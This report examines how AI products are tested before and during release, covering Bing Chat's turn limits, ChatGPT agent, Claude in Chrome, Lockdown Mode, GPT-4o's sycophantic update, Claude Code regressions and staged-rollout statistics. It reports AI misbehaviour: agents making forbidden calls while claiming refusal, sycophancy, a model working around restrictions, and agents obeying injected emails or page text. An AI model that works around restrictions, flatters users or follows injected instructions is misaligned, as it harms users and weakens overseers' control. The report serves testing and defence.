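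Even with the cautious version, there were 219 runs in which a model made the forbidden call and then refused in its final message. A tester who read only the messages would have recorded those runs as safe. Software that blocked forbidden calls reduced leaks of personal data in all six models, but the models attempted such calls as often as they did without it.

### Longer tasks and longer sessions

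Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 580 scenarios, such as managing a calendar or handling customers' orders. A run counted as correct only if both the answer and the sequence of tool calls were right. The best combination of model and software averaged 74.8%. Most of the researchers work for Vectara, which sells one of the agent platforms tested.

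Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78.2% in scenarios with one available tool and 62.3% in those with seven. The drop was larger when more steps depended on earlier ones, from 82.3% with one such step to 51.2% with seven. The scenarios differ, and the longer ones may be harder for other reasons, so these figures don't isolate the effect of length.

These results show why a developer can't calculate an agent's success rate on long tasks from its rate on short ones. If each step had an independent 82.3% chance of success, all seven steps would succeed about 26% of the time (0.823⁷), roughly half the rate that Naik and colleagues observed. Perhaps the agent recovers from some mistakes, or the steps within a long task are easier. The developer would have to run the long tasks to learn the actual rate.

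Naik and colleagues found that the choice of software framework usually changed a model's score by only two or three points, whereas harnesses had large effects in the chemistry tests. This is probably because Naik and colleagues gave every framework the same instructions and tools, while each scientific harness came with its own.

In longer sessions, a user can also lead an agent gradually towards something it should refuse. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 157 sequences of requests in a simulated office. Each sequence starts with harmless file edits, and most later include a request that would leave a file in an unsafe state, for example by weakening an approval rule or falsifying a training record. The researchers inspected the files and ignored what the agent said about them. Across nine models, the agents made the unsafe change in 44.4% of cases.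 Claude Haiku 4.5 did so least often, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite most often, at 92.9%.

The 44.4% failure rate doesn't show how much the gradual approach adds. To measure that, a tester has to compare it with the failure rate for the same request made at the start of a session. The researchers did vary the harness, and in OpenAI's Codex, GPT-5.3 made the unsafe change only 3.8% of the time, but it also did less of the harmless work. An agent that does little will look safe on any test that counts only harmful actions.

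In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on 750 tasks in food delivery, shopping and travel booking, and tampered with what the agents read, remembered or received from their tools. In one case, an agent had noted the user's allergy but still ordered a product containing the allergen because someone had planted misleading text in the product's description. The attacks succeeded between 25% and 60% of the time, depending on the agent. They did not test a version without tools, so their figures, too, show how exposed these agents are and not how much the tools changed their behaviour.

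### From "test it with the features on" to "it can't be tested"

Despite their different methods, the studies all show that a developer planning to ship memory or tools cannot rely on tests of the model without them. This does not establish that a product with these features is untestable, or that the developer should leave them out.

These studies suggest that such features can be tested before release. Each study tested models with the feature on, and most did so without access to a released product's users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used only invented people, and Jain and colleagues used 38 real ones. A company could run the same comparisons on its own product before release, and more accurately, because it has the actual memory system and instructions. Outside researchers have to build imitations, so when they can't say how a commercial assistant behaves with memory on, it is because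 they lack access, not because memory itself can't be tested.

Leaving out memory would not always remove the largest source of variation. Without a profile, the models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed unwilling to hear disagreement, and in 14% when the user seemed open to it. That gap of about 20 points is nearly three times the average effect of a profile, and it depends on the user's tone, which developers cannot control by switching off a feature.

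The argument for restriction is stronger when it rests on how irregular the effects are. A developer can't test a model without memory and then add a standard correction for inappropriate agreement, because memory's effect varies too much between models. A 7-point correction would be far too large for Claude 4.6 Opus and far too small for GPT-4o Mini. A developer can avoid this problem by measuring its own model with memory, but it has to measure again whenever it changes the model, the memory system or the instructions.

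The effects of different features or kinds of context also do not simply add up. In the Meta study, a profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points, and a long conversation with the same invented user raised it by about 1.7. Both together raised it by 3.53 points, less than half of what a tester would have predicted by adding the separate effects.

A sceptic can also object that tests with the features on are still artificial. Two weeks of a student's questions cover far less than two years of someone's life, and an invented user may be easier for a model to interpret than a real one. None of these experiments compared a forecast with what users encountered after release, so they don't show how accurate such a forecast could be.

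These results show that the amount of change depends on the behaviour in question and on how hard the testers look. A tester who put GPT-6-Luna into a scientific harness and made only direct requests would have found no increase in harmful answers. That finding would have been correct for users who ask once and give up, but the tester would have missed the risk from users who keep rewriting a request until it works.

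## What have restrictions on features achieved, and what have they cost?

Restrictions on released AI products have stopped some failures within days and closed some routes for attackers. Many have been temporary. Microsoft began lengthening Bing Chat's sessions five days after shortening them, and OpenAI's newer agents do several things that it barred ChatGPT agent from doing. Developers usually explain why they impose a limit but publish much less about why they think it is safe to lift one. Anthropic was an exception with its browser agent, reporting how often attacks succeeded both when it began a small pilot and when it dropped some of the main restrictions.

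### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened Bing Chat, a chatbot built into its search engine, to a limited group of users in February 2023. At first it set no limit on conversation length, and some users chatted for two hours. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post written after the first week, says that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. Microsoft suspected that the model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to copy the user's tone. Several publications described conversations in which the chatbot seemed depressed or unhinged, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023).

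Microsoft then capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, counting one question and one reply as a turn. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and the model no longer received the earlier text. In a second post, also titled *The new Bing & Edge*, Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

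The 1% figure doesn't measure how many people the cap affected. If Microsoft counted questions and replies separately, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the figure covers only conversations of at least 25 turns and leaves out those of 6 to 24, which also exceeded the new five-turn limit. The cap was also well below the 15 questions at which Microsoft had reported trouble, so it cut short conversations of a length that the company had not described as a problem.

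Users asked for longer chats, and five days after imposing the cap, Microsoft raised it to six turns per session and 60 per day, as it announced in *The new Bing and Edge*. It later added a counter showing how much of a session was left and relaxed some unnecessary constraints on the chatbot's replies. The session limit reached eight, fell back to six, which a Microsoft executive called a "regression", and rose to ten on 8 March. By 1 June it was 30 turns per session and 300 per day, as Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*.

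When Microsoft raised the limit to ten, another executive credited steady engineering progress but gave no figures. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the model had become better at long conversations or the company had become more tolerant of odd ones.

Supporters of restriction can point out that the cap worked without a new model or a full understanding of the failure, because it ended conversations before they reached the length at which the trouble had appeared. It also made the product easier to test, since testers only had to cover conversations of up to five turns. If Microsoft had launched with that limit and raised it as it tested longer conversations, far fewer users would have received the strange replies.

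People who favour monitoring can cite Microsoft, which conceded that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions and said it was running the preview to discover unusual uses like these. With a five-turn limit from the start, users couldn't have exposed the failure, and Microsoft would have had less reason to look for it.

Microsoft's concession covers only the tests it was running, though, and it could have run others. A paid tester can chat for two hours, and researchers have since automated long sequences of requests to agents. Predicting what people would talk about for that long would have been harder, and Microsoft had not fully expected them to use a search engine's chatbot for social entertainment. Microsoft found the failure through monitoring and contained it with a restriction. The restriction was better informed because it came second, since before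 release Microsoft would have had to guess at what length conversations went wrong.

### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent without memory or custom developer messages, and with limits on its terminal and Watch Mode for sensitive sites. The company said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) that the agent's wider set of tools and larger audience made it riskier overall than its predecessors.

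OpenAI's test results gave it reason to be cautious. The new agent resisted 67% of attacks designed to make it fetch and give away private data, compared with 75% for Operator, an earlier OpenAI browser agent, running on the o3 model. For attacks on data already in the conversation, the new agent resisted 78% and Operator 80%. The new agent was better than Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions on web pages, but it was somewhat easier to trick into leaking data, and OpenAI was giving it more tools.

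OpenAI disabled memory to prevent this kind of theft, but the restriction also saved a lot of testing.

Suppose the company wants to test 100 malicious web pages against 20 ordinary tasks, such as booking a table or comparing prices. That makes 2,000 combinations. With memory on, the agent's response might also depend on what it knows about the user, so the testers would need a range of invented memories. Fifty of them would raise the number of combinations to 100,000. Testers would also have to run several tasks in a row, because a hidden instruction might get the agent to save something that affects a later task. Switching memory off brings the number back to 2,000, and each combination needs only one task. (All these figures are invented.)

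The other restrictions also left less to test. Without custom developer messages, testers had to check one possible pair of conflicting instructions instead of three. The limits on the terminal left them a short list of permitted exchanges to test.

Testers still faced a lot of variation. The agent's browser kept cookies between sessions, so users could stay logged in to websites. Users could also connect their email and files. The freelance designer's inbox contains years of free text about her clients, much as a memory feature would.

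Supervision reduces the harm from a mistake, but the developer then has to test whether the agent asks for approval when it should, and whether users notice errors when it does. OpenAI measured the first. The agent asked for approval before 91% of the actions that required it, a figure the company considered an underestimate, and before at least 99.9% of the most critical ones, such as financial transactions. Testers also tried by hand to get the agent to share sensitive data by mistake in eight tasks, and it passed all eight. At 95% confidence, that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%, so OpenAI had good reason to keep a person supervising the agent.

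### Which limits OpenAI has lifted

OpenAI relaxed these limits mainly by replacing the product. Its *ChatGPT agent* (2025) release notes list the July launch and an August extension to Enterprise and Edu customers, but no change to the restrictions. The *ChatGPT agent* help page now directs users to a successor, ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI introduced in July 2026.

Memory first returned, in a different form, in Atlas, a web browser that OpenAI has since retired. Its agent could use memories of sites the user had visited, if the user enabled them, and could work on sites where the user was already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. Users could also write custom instructions for the agent, though these differ from the messages of business customers that OpenAI had excluded in 2025. ChatGPT Work also has memory, according to *Unpacking ChatGPT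 Work* (Shlok, 2026), an outside reconstruction of the product. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents with their own memory that keep working between conversations.

ChatGPT Work launched with a new restriction. Its "cloud browser", which runs on OpenAI's computers, could open only public pages. According to the first version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the browser did not accept passwords or complete payments, and a task stopped if a site required either. On 25 August, less than seven weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that the browser could work on some sites that require a login. Notebookcheck pointed out that OpenAI's documentation had said the opposite shortly before.

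The revised version of *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes several checks that OpenAI has put in place of the ban. A second model looks for signs of phishing before the user sees a login form. The user then types the password into a form that the main model can't read. By default, the user must also approve each new website. The agent asks before making a booking or payment, or taking any other action that is hard to reverse. The rule on supervision has changed more than the rule on passwords. ChatGPT agent paused on sensitive sites when its user left, while the cloud browser can continue a task on a signed-in site after the user has closed the computer.

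The evidence behind these decisions is mostly private. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* announced the login feature and described its safeguards but gave no test results. OpenAI may well have measured how often attacks succeed against the new design, but its users can't compare that rate with the 67% and 78% from 2025.

People who connected their medical records to ChatGPT could choose whether it had to ask each time before using them. In September 2026, OpenAI stopped making "ask each time" the default for new connections, because more than 70% of users had already chosen to let ChatGPT use the data without asking. ChatGPT still asks before sensitive actions, such as emailing someone else a training plan based on the data. The figure is good evidence that most users found the requests unnecessary, but it does not measure how often the requests had prevented a mistake.

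OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is unlikely ever to be fully solved. If that is right, a developer that withholds a feature until the problem is solved will probably never release it, so it has to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

### Anthropic's browser pilot

In August 2025 Anthropic offered a browser agent, Claude for Chrome, to 1,000 subscribers. The agent could read pages, click buttons and fill in forms. It had to ask before high-risk actions such as purchases, and Anthropic blocked it from some categories of website, including financial services. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, the company started small because its defences were not yet good enough for a general release and its internal tests couldn't reproduce the requests people make, the sites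 they visit or the way malicious content appears in practice.

Anthropic had tested the agent on 123 cases of prompt injection. In one, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted them without asking. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new defences and 11.2% with them. Anthropic ran these tests in an optional autonomous mode that asked for fewer approvals than the default, so the agent was less restricted than it would be for most pilot users.

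Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when releasing such an agent without complete protection would be a good idea. The rate measures how often attacks succeed, not how often ordinary tasks go wrong. But attackers can try more than once, and if each attempt independently had an 11.2% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once about 70% of the time (1 − 0.888¹⁰).

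In 2026 Anthropic made the product, now called Claude in Chrome, available on every paid plan and, by default, stopped requiring approval for each action. The company relied on results reported in its *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. Its newest models had resisted every attack in an earlier test, so it switched to testing them against stronger attacks devised by professional red-teamers. The defences include probes that scan web content for likely attacks and a classifier that checks each action against the user's request.

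| Test | Model and defences | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | No new defences | 23.6% |
| Pilot, August 2025 | New defences | 11.2% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, no added defences | 17.6% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 with the best defences of November 2025 | 16.7% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Claude Opus 5, no added defences | 3.8% |
| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Claude Opus 5 with probes and classifier | 0% |
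| Stronger attacks, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 with probes and classifier | 0.3% |

The rates from the pilot and from 2026 aren't directly comparable because the attacks differ, but the improvement within the 2026 tests is large. Anthropic also manually confirmed that the attacks that still succeeded were in low-severity situations. This is much better public evidence for lifting a restriction than either Microsoft or OpenAI gave.

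Anthropic's results are evidence only about the attacks it tested. The defences of November 2025 barely reduced the success rate of the attacks in the 2026 tests, and the current defences could do as badly against attacks that nobody has devised yet. Anthropic also reports percentages without the number of attempts, so where it reports zero, readers can't use the rule of three to put an upper bound on the true success rate. Even a 0.3% rate matters if attackers are persistent, because a hundred independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once.

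The pilot's contribution is unclear. Anthropic trains its models on a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside red-teamers and monitoring of real use, and does not say what share came from each. Seeing few or no attacks during the pilot would not have been reassuring, since criminals have little reason to target an extension with 1,000 users. The company also advised those users to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information, so the pilot could provide little data about the sites where an attack would do the most damage.

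### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI took another approach in February 2026 by letting some customers restrict ChatGPT themselves. Its Lockdown Mode setting limits or turns off features that connect ChatGPT to the outside world. It was initially for organizations, but OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) lists live web access, images in responses, the agent mode, file downloads and live connections to other apps among the affected features. The company says the setting trades functionality for stricter protection and that most users don't need it.

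In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so it sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognize an attack. If a saved page contains a hidden instruction to send the user's bank details to a stranger, the model might try to obey, but it can't send them by browsing. Lockdown Mode closes the routes by which data could leave, whereas disabling memory in ChatGPT agent, as OpenAI did, removed some of the data that an attacker could steal.

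Blocking network requests makes data leaks much easier to test for. Engineers can check a block like other software, because a request either leaves the network or does not. Measuring how often a model resists an attack requires many runs, and the result depends on which attacks the testers choose. However, the block doesn't stop hidden instructions from distorting the model's answer. Administrators can also allow apps that their organization needs for some of its work, and each one could let data out.

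An optional restriction spares most users the inconvenience, but it protects only those who know they need it. It also gives the developer another configuration to test. OpenAI says the mode is for people such as executives and security teams, who probably understand the risk better than the freelance designer does. For everyone else, the company labels certain features "Elevated Risk". It plans to remove the label from each feature once the defences are good enough for general use, but has not said what test result would meet that standard.

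### The costs

The most direct drawback of restrictions is that they make a product less useful. When the cloud browser could open only public pages, it could look for flights or check whether a restaurant had a table. After OpenAI allowed logins, its examples included comparing plans in a utility account and reconciling invoices in accounting software. The designer who wants an assistant to chase her overdue invoices would have had little use for the first version.

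Restrictions also affect some users more than others. Microsoft's cap made no difference to someone who asked Bing two questions, but it took away most of what people who had longer conversations valued. These heavy users are the most likely to reveal how a product behaves in unusual conditions, so a restriction that affects few people can still deprive the developer of much of its information about the product.

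Restrictions may also drive users to less restricted products. If the designer's browser agent won't open her bank's website, she might install one that will. She would face the same or greater risk, and the first developer could no longer monitor what happened. Competition also affects developers. When Anthropic announced its pilot, it said that the browser agents already appearing made its safety work especially urgent, and eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* described the release as a cautious step into the "AI browser wars".

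But this evidence shows pressure on companies, not that users left. To measure whether limits drive users away, a developer would have to give similar groups of users different limits and compare how many stayed. Users may also find a safer alternative from the same company. While OpenAI's cloud browser still refused logins, the company's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* described a browser that accepted them and showed the user and the model the same page. Users who needed to log in could therefore do so in a browser where the agent was easier to watch.

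The developer also loses data about the feature it withholds. After Microsoft capped conversations at five turns, it could not learn from ordinary users whether a new version of the model could handle fifteen. It had to test longer conversations internally or allow them for some users, and it chose to raise the limit in small steps. A developer that never takes such a step can end up keeping a restriction because it lacks evidence that the restriction itself prevents it from collecting.

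Testing can supply part of what is missing. OpenAI trained a model to attack the agent in Atlas by trying an attack in simulation and revising it based on the agent's reaction. The model found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. In one, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead of writing the out-of-office reply the user had asked for. OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent against these attacks and released it to all Atlas users.

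Developers can run such tests on a feature they have not released, so they can still collect some data about attacks while withholding it. They learn less about ordinary use, since tests with an automated attacker do not show which tasks people will delegate or which approvals they will click through without reading. Releasing the feature provides this information, but some users may be harmed before the developer can respond. OpenAI's security chief promised that the company would quickly identify and block attacks on Atlas. Willison welcomed the plan because OpenAI can watch for new attacks across all its users, but he added that it was still bad news for the people caught by an attack before OpenAI had identified it.

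## What can a staged rollout detect?

A staged rollout lets a developer see how people use a feature while limiting how many people receive it, and a control group lets the developer compare the new version with the old one. The method comes from ordinary software, where it is good at finding failures that happen often, appear within days and leave a record that a program can count. AI products also fail in ways that take months to appear or that no program counts. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users in a small trial had liked, then withdrew it within days because it flattered users.

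### From staff to everyone

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system for releasing features at Uber. In its example, a feature reaches everyone in five one-day stages.

| Day | Users with the new version | Control group | Users outside the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 98% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
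| 4 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The control group keeps the old version. The developer assigns users to groups at random, so any difference between the groups comes from the new version or from luck. A statistical test calculates how often luck alone would produce a difference that large. Uber's software tracks measures such as the share of sessions in which the app crashes. If the new version does significantly worse, the software alerts the engineers, and they or the system turn the feature off. On the fifth day nobody is left in the control group, so from then on the developer can compare the new version only with past records.

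The same two groups can be used for an A/B test, a randomized comparison of two versions. According to Zhao and colleagues, a standard A/B test is meant to show whether a feature is a success, while a staged rollout is meant to show whether it is making something worse. A version can pass the A/B test and fail the staged rollout if the measure of success doesn't capture the damage.

AI developers usually begin a staged rollout with their own staff. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft chooses a model for Copilot's code suggestions. Microsoft runs automated tests on the candidates, has staff use the strongest ones in the editor, and then A/B tests the best of those on a small random fraction of users, mostly for one or two weeks. Staff noticed that one model wrote the right code but put it in the wrong place, often a line or a few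 lines off. Neither the automated tests nor the A/B tests had detected this. Microsoft then built 19 test cases from faults that staff had found and now screens candidates with them.

Staff can describe faults that nobody had thought to measure. But they know the product unusually well, use it for their own kind of work, and may not have the same version as customers. The next stage is often an early release to volunteers, who expect faults and write about them in detail. They are likely to be keener than most users, though, so their failure rate is a poor estimate of everyone else's.

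Releasing to a random share of ordinary users avoids that problem. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on developing chat models for a public product, reports a week-long test that compared about 10% of traffic on the new model with another 10% kept as the control group.

Releasing a feature by subscription plan also limits exposure but gives no such comparison. In May 2026 OpenAI gave enhanced personalization to ChatGPT's Plus and Pro subscribers first, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). If those subscribers had complained more than free users, the cause could have been the feature or some other difference between paying and free users.

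### How many conversations it takes

Suppose the old version of the designer's assistant emails the wrong person in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, and a new version does so in 2. The developer wants to detect the increase with the usual safeguards. If the versions are equally good, the chance of a false alarm should be 5% (the significance level). If the new one really is twice as bad, the chance of noticing should be 80% (the power). Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, give the standard formula for the number of conversations needed in each group:

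*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*²

Here *p* is the average of the two failure rates, 0.00015, and *d* is the difference between them, 0.0001. The values *z*₁ = 1.96 and *z*₂ = 0.84 correspond to 5% significance and 80% power, and the square of their sum is about 7.85. The result is

*n* = 2 × 0.00015 × 0.99985 × 7.85 / 0.0001² ≈ 235,000

With 235,000 conversations in each group, the developer can expect about 24 misdirected emails from the old version and 47 from the new one. Luck alone typically changes the difference between two such counts by about 8, so a gap of about 23 is unlikely to be luck. With 10,000 conversations in each group, the expected counts would be one and two, and the developer couldn't tell the versions apart.

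The number depends heavily on how rare the failure is and how small a change the developer wants to detect.

| Old failure rate | New failure rate | Conversations needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 2,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in 10,000 | 16.5 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 2 in 1 million | 23.5 million |

A product with 100 million conversations a day can put 1% of them in each group and reach 235,000 per group in under six hours. A product with 50,000 conversations a day would need about 470 days at 1%, or 24 days at 20%. A small developer therefore has to expose a much larger share of its users to learn the same thing.

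The formula also assumes that conversations are independent, but someone who chases invoices every Friday will run into the same fault repeatedly. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which the simple formula requires 1,440 sessions, while a calculation that allows for repeat visits requires 949 users, who produce about 3,990 sessions. At their company, Apple, one experiment planned for a week turned out to need four weeks.

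The developer also has to identify the failures, which is harder because the software can't distinguish an email sent to the wrong person from any other email. If the developer relies on complaints, and one victim in 100 complains, it observes rates of 1 and 2 per million and needs 23.5 million conversations in each group. It could instead have another model read the conversations. But if that model catches every misdirected email and also wrongly flags 1% of the good conversations, the false flags far outnumber the real ones, so the comparison requires about 16 million conversations in each group.

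Developers also want to check the results early, so that they can stop a bad release before it does much harm. With an ordinary test, each extra look raises the chance of a false alarm. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how engineers at Netflix kept rechecking tests designed for a single use, then replaced them with sequential tests, which keep the false-alarm rate fixed however often someone looks. The engineers also stopped comparing only averages, because two versions of the Netflix app can take the same average time to start a film while one makes a few viewers wait far longer. An AI assistant's average rating can similarly hide poor results for a minority of users.

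Tracking more measures makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures, each tested at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. In Microsoft's Copilot tests, a new model must not significantly worsen any of the guardrail measures, which include accepted and dismissed suggestions. But *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* cautions that finding no significant difference does not show that two versions are equally good. In the example above, a test with 10,000 conversations in each group would usually find no significant rise in misdirected emails even though the rate had doubled.

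Users can also change what they ask for in response to the new version. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) illustrates this with two invented models that draft emails. Both produce a usable draft for 90% of routine requests. For difficult ones, the old model succeeds 30% of the time and the new one 70%. The new model's routine drafts are more often excellent, which encourages users to bring it a difficult email next. Over two rounds of requests, the old model succeeds about 87% of the time and the new one 81%. An A/B test that counted only successes would favour the old model, although the new one is at least as good at both kinds of email. To avoid that mistake, a developer has to record which tasks users attempt as well as how often the model succeeds.

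A short test can mislead in the other direction too. Li points out that users who have learned what the old model can't do may not try those tasks on the new one before the test ends. According to *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), trial releases to a small group are standard practice in software, but few researchers have worked out how to apply them to models when the incoming data is changing.

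### GPT-4o, April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o went through most of the usual stages, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI ran fixed sets of test questions and safety checks, had experienced staff spend time with the model, and then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. It compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the people in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process.

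OpenAI decided to trust the users and began the rollout on Thursday 24 April, finishing it the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce these behaviours. On Monday, three days after the full release, it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the earlier version back first. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

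The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company initially thought that together they may have weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing changes one at a time can miss such interactions, although OpenAI also tested the combined model before release.

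A larger A/B test would probably not have helped. OpenAI had trained and judged the model partly on thumbs ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in both training and testing. Ten times as many users would have made OpenAI more certain that people liked the model, which was true, but OpenAI still would have had no measure of the harm.

OpenAI had released updates on similar evidence before. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI dropped new GPT-4o, won’t say what changed*, it shipped a version of GPT-4o in August 2024 because experiments and feedback suggested that users preferred it. The company said at the time that it was still researching how to measure such changes in behaviour in detail.

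Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the expert testers. OpenAI came to a similar view and said it would in future block a release on qualitative grounds even when the A/B results looked good. In the company's defence, the testers' complaint was vague, and a developer that stopped every release that felt slightly off to somebody would release very little. But OpenAI could have delayed the update while it worked out what the testers were noticing and built a test for it.

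It is less clear why a weekend of general use exposed what the A/B test had missed. OpenAI says that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback. This may be partly because people in a small test cannot know that others are getting the same flattery, whereas after the release they could compare answers in public. OpenAI went from a small test to all users in about a day, so by the time it recognised the problem, it could no longer confine it to a smaller group.

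### Claude Code, March–April 2026

Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code in six weeks, and users complained that the coding agent had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the decline to all three changes.

| Change | In effect | What went wrong | Why Anthropic's checks missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, for faster answers | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the agent less intelligent | Internal tests showed only a slight loss |
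| Old reasoning cleared from sessions idle for over an hour | 26 March to 10 April | A bug cleared it again on every later turn | Only resumed sessions were affected, and other experiments hid the bug |
| Instruction to keep messages short | 16 to 20 April | The quality of the code fell | The first set of tests showed no loss; a broader set later found a 3% drop |

The second change caused the strangest behaviour. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning, so the reasons for each edit remain available. Anthropic meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session, but a bug made the deletion repeat. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things and repeat itself. The bug came from the interaction between the software that manages the agent's context, Anthropic's API and the model's extended reasoning.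 Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch it.

Staff use failed to catch the bug partly because staff were not using the same version as customers. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug hard to reproduce. A separate change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when Anthropic tested public versions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It now plans to have more staff use exactly the version that customers get.

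The changes overlapped, which made the decline harder to recognise. Each one affected a different group of users at a different time, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent loss of quality, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation in feedback. In a hypothetical case, 2% of sessions lead to a complaint, and a bug doubles that rate in the one session in 20 that it affects. The overall complaint rate rises only to 2.1%, and by the formula above the developer needs about 315,000 sessions in each group to detect the rise. If the developer knows which kind of session is affected and compares only those, it needs about 1,140 of them in each group, which it can collect from about 23,000 sessions of all kinds.

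These failures aren't a fair test of staged rollouts, because Anthropic does not describe using one for any of the three changes. It promised gradual rollouts and longer trial periods for future changes that might make the agent less capable. It could already test changes on a small share of customers. In the same week as the report, it tested a pricing change on about 2% of new sign-ups (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). A trial with a control group might well have caught the bug, because Anthropic believes the bug also made customers use up their allowances faster, and software can measure usage without reading any conversations.

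Users found the problems instead. Anthropic credits those who sent feedback through the product or posted specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. Such reports can describe a fault that the developer never thought to measure, but they help only if the developer believes them. According to Nolan, Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame, and some customers said they had cancelled their subscriptions. The first change stayed in place for 34 days.

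### OpenAI's long-running model, 2026

In a third case, a developer found the problem while only some of its own staff had access. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods. Earlier models would usually stop and return to the user when they hit a restriction, but the new one often kept trying and sometimes worked around it. OpenAI's existing tests had not revealed this behavior, and the company paused access after seeing it.

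OpenAI did not need a control group to recognise this behaviour. A comparison is necessary when the old version fails in the same way and the question is whether the new one fails more often. If the old version never failed that way, a single clear case is enough. By the rule of three, if a failure occurs twice in 10,000 sessions, about 15,000 sessions give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Detecting a doubling of the failure rate takes 235,000 sessions per group. A person or a monitoring system still has to recognise the case, which is difficult in long tasks because each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence does something the user would not have approved.

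Before restoring limited internal access, OpenAI built new tests from the failures it had seen and trained the model to remember instructions better over long tasks. It also added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. The company then replayed a small number of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In July 2026, it said it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since restoring access.

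The evidence for the new safeguards is encouraging but thin. OpenAI does not say how many sessions took place after access returned, so readers can't put an upper bound on the failure rate. The company also relies partly on the monitor to detect circumvention, so if the monitor missed some cases, the record would understate how often it happened.

OpenAI presents the episode as support for iterative deployment, on the grounds that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do. Limited access did let the company stop before the model reached customers. But one of the main examples in OpenAI's account occurred in an internal evaluation, so testers can find this kind of behaviour before anyone uses the model for real work if they give it long enough tasks. The existing tests suited models that worked for shorter periods.

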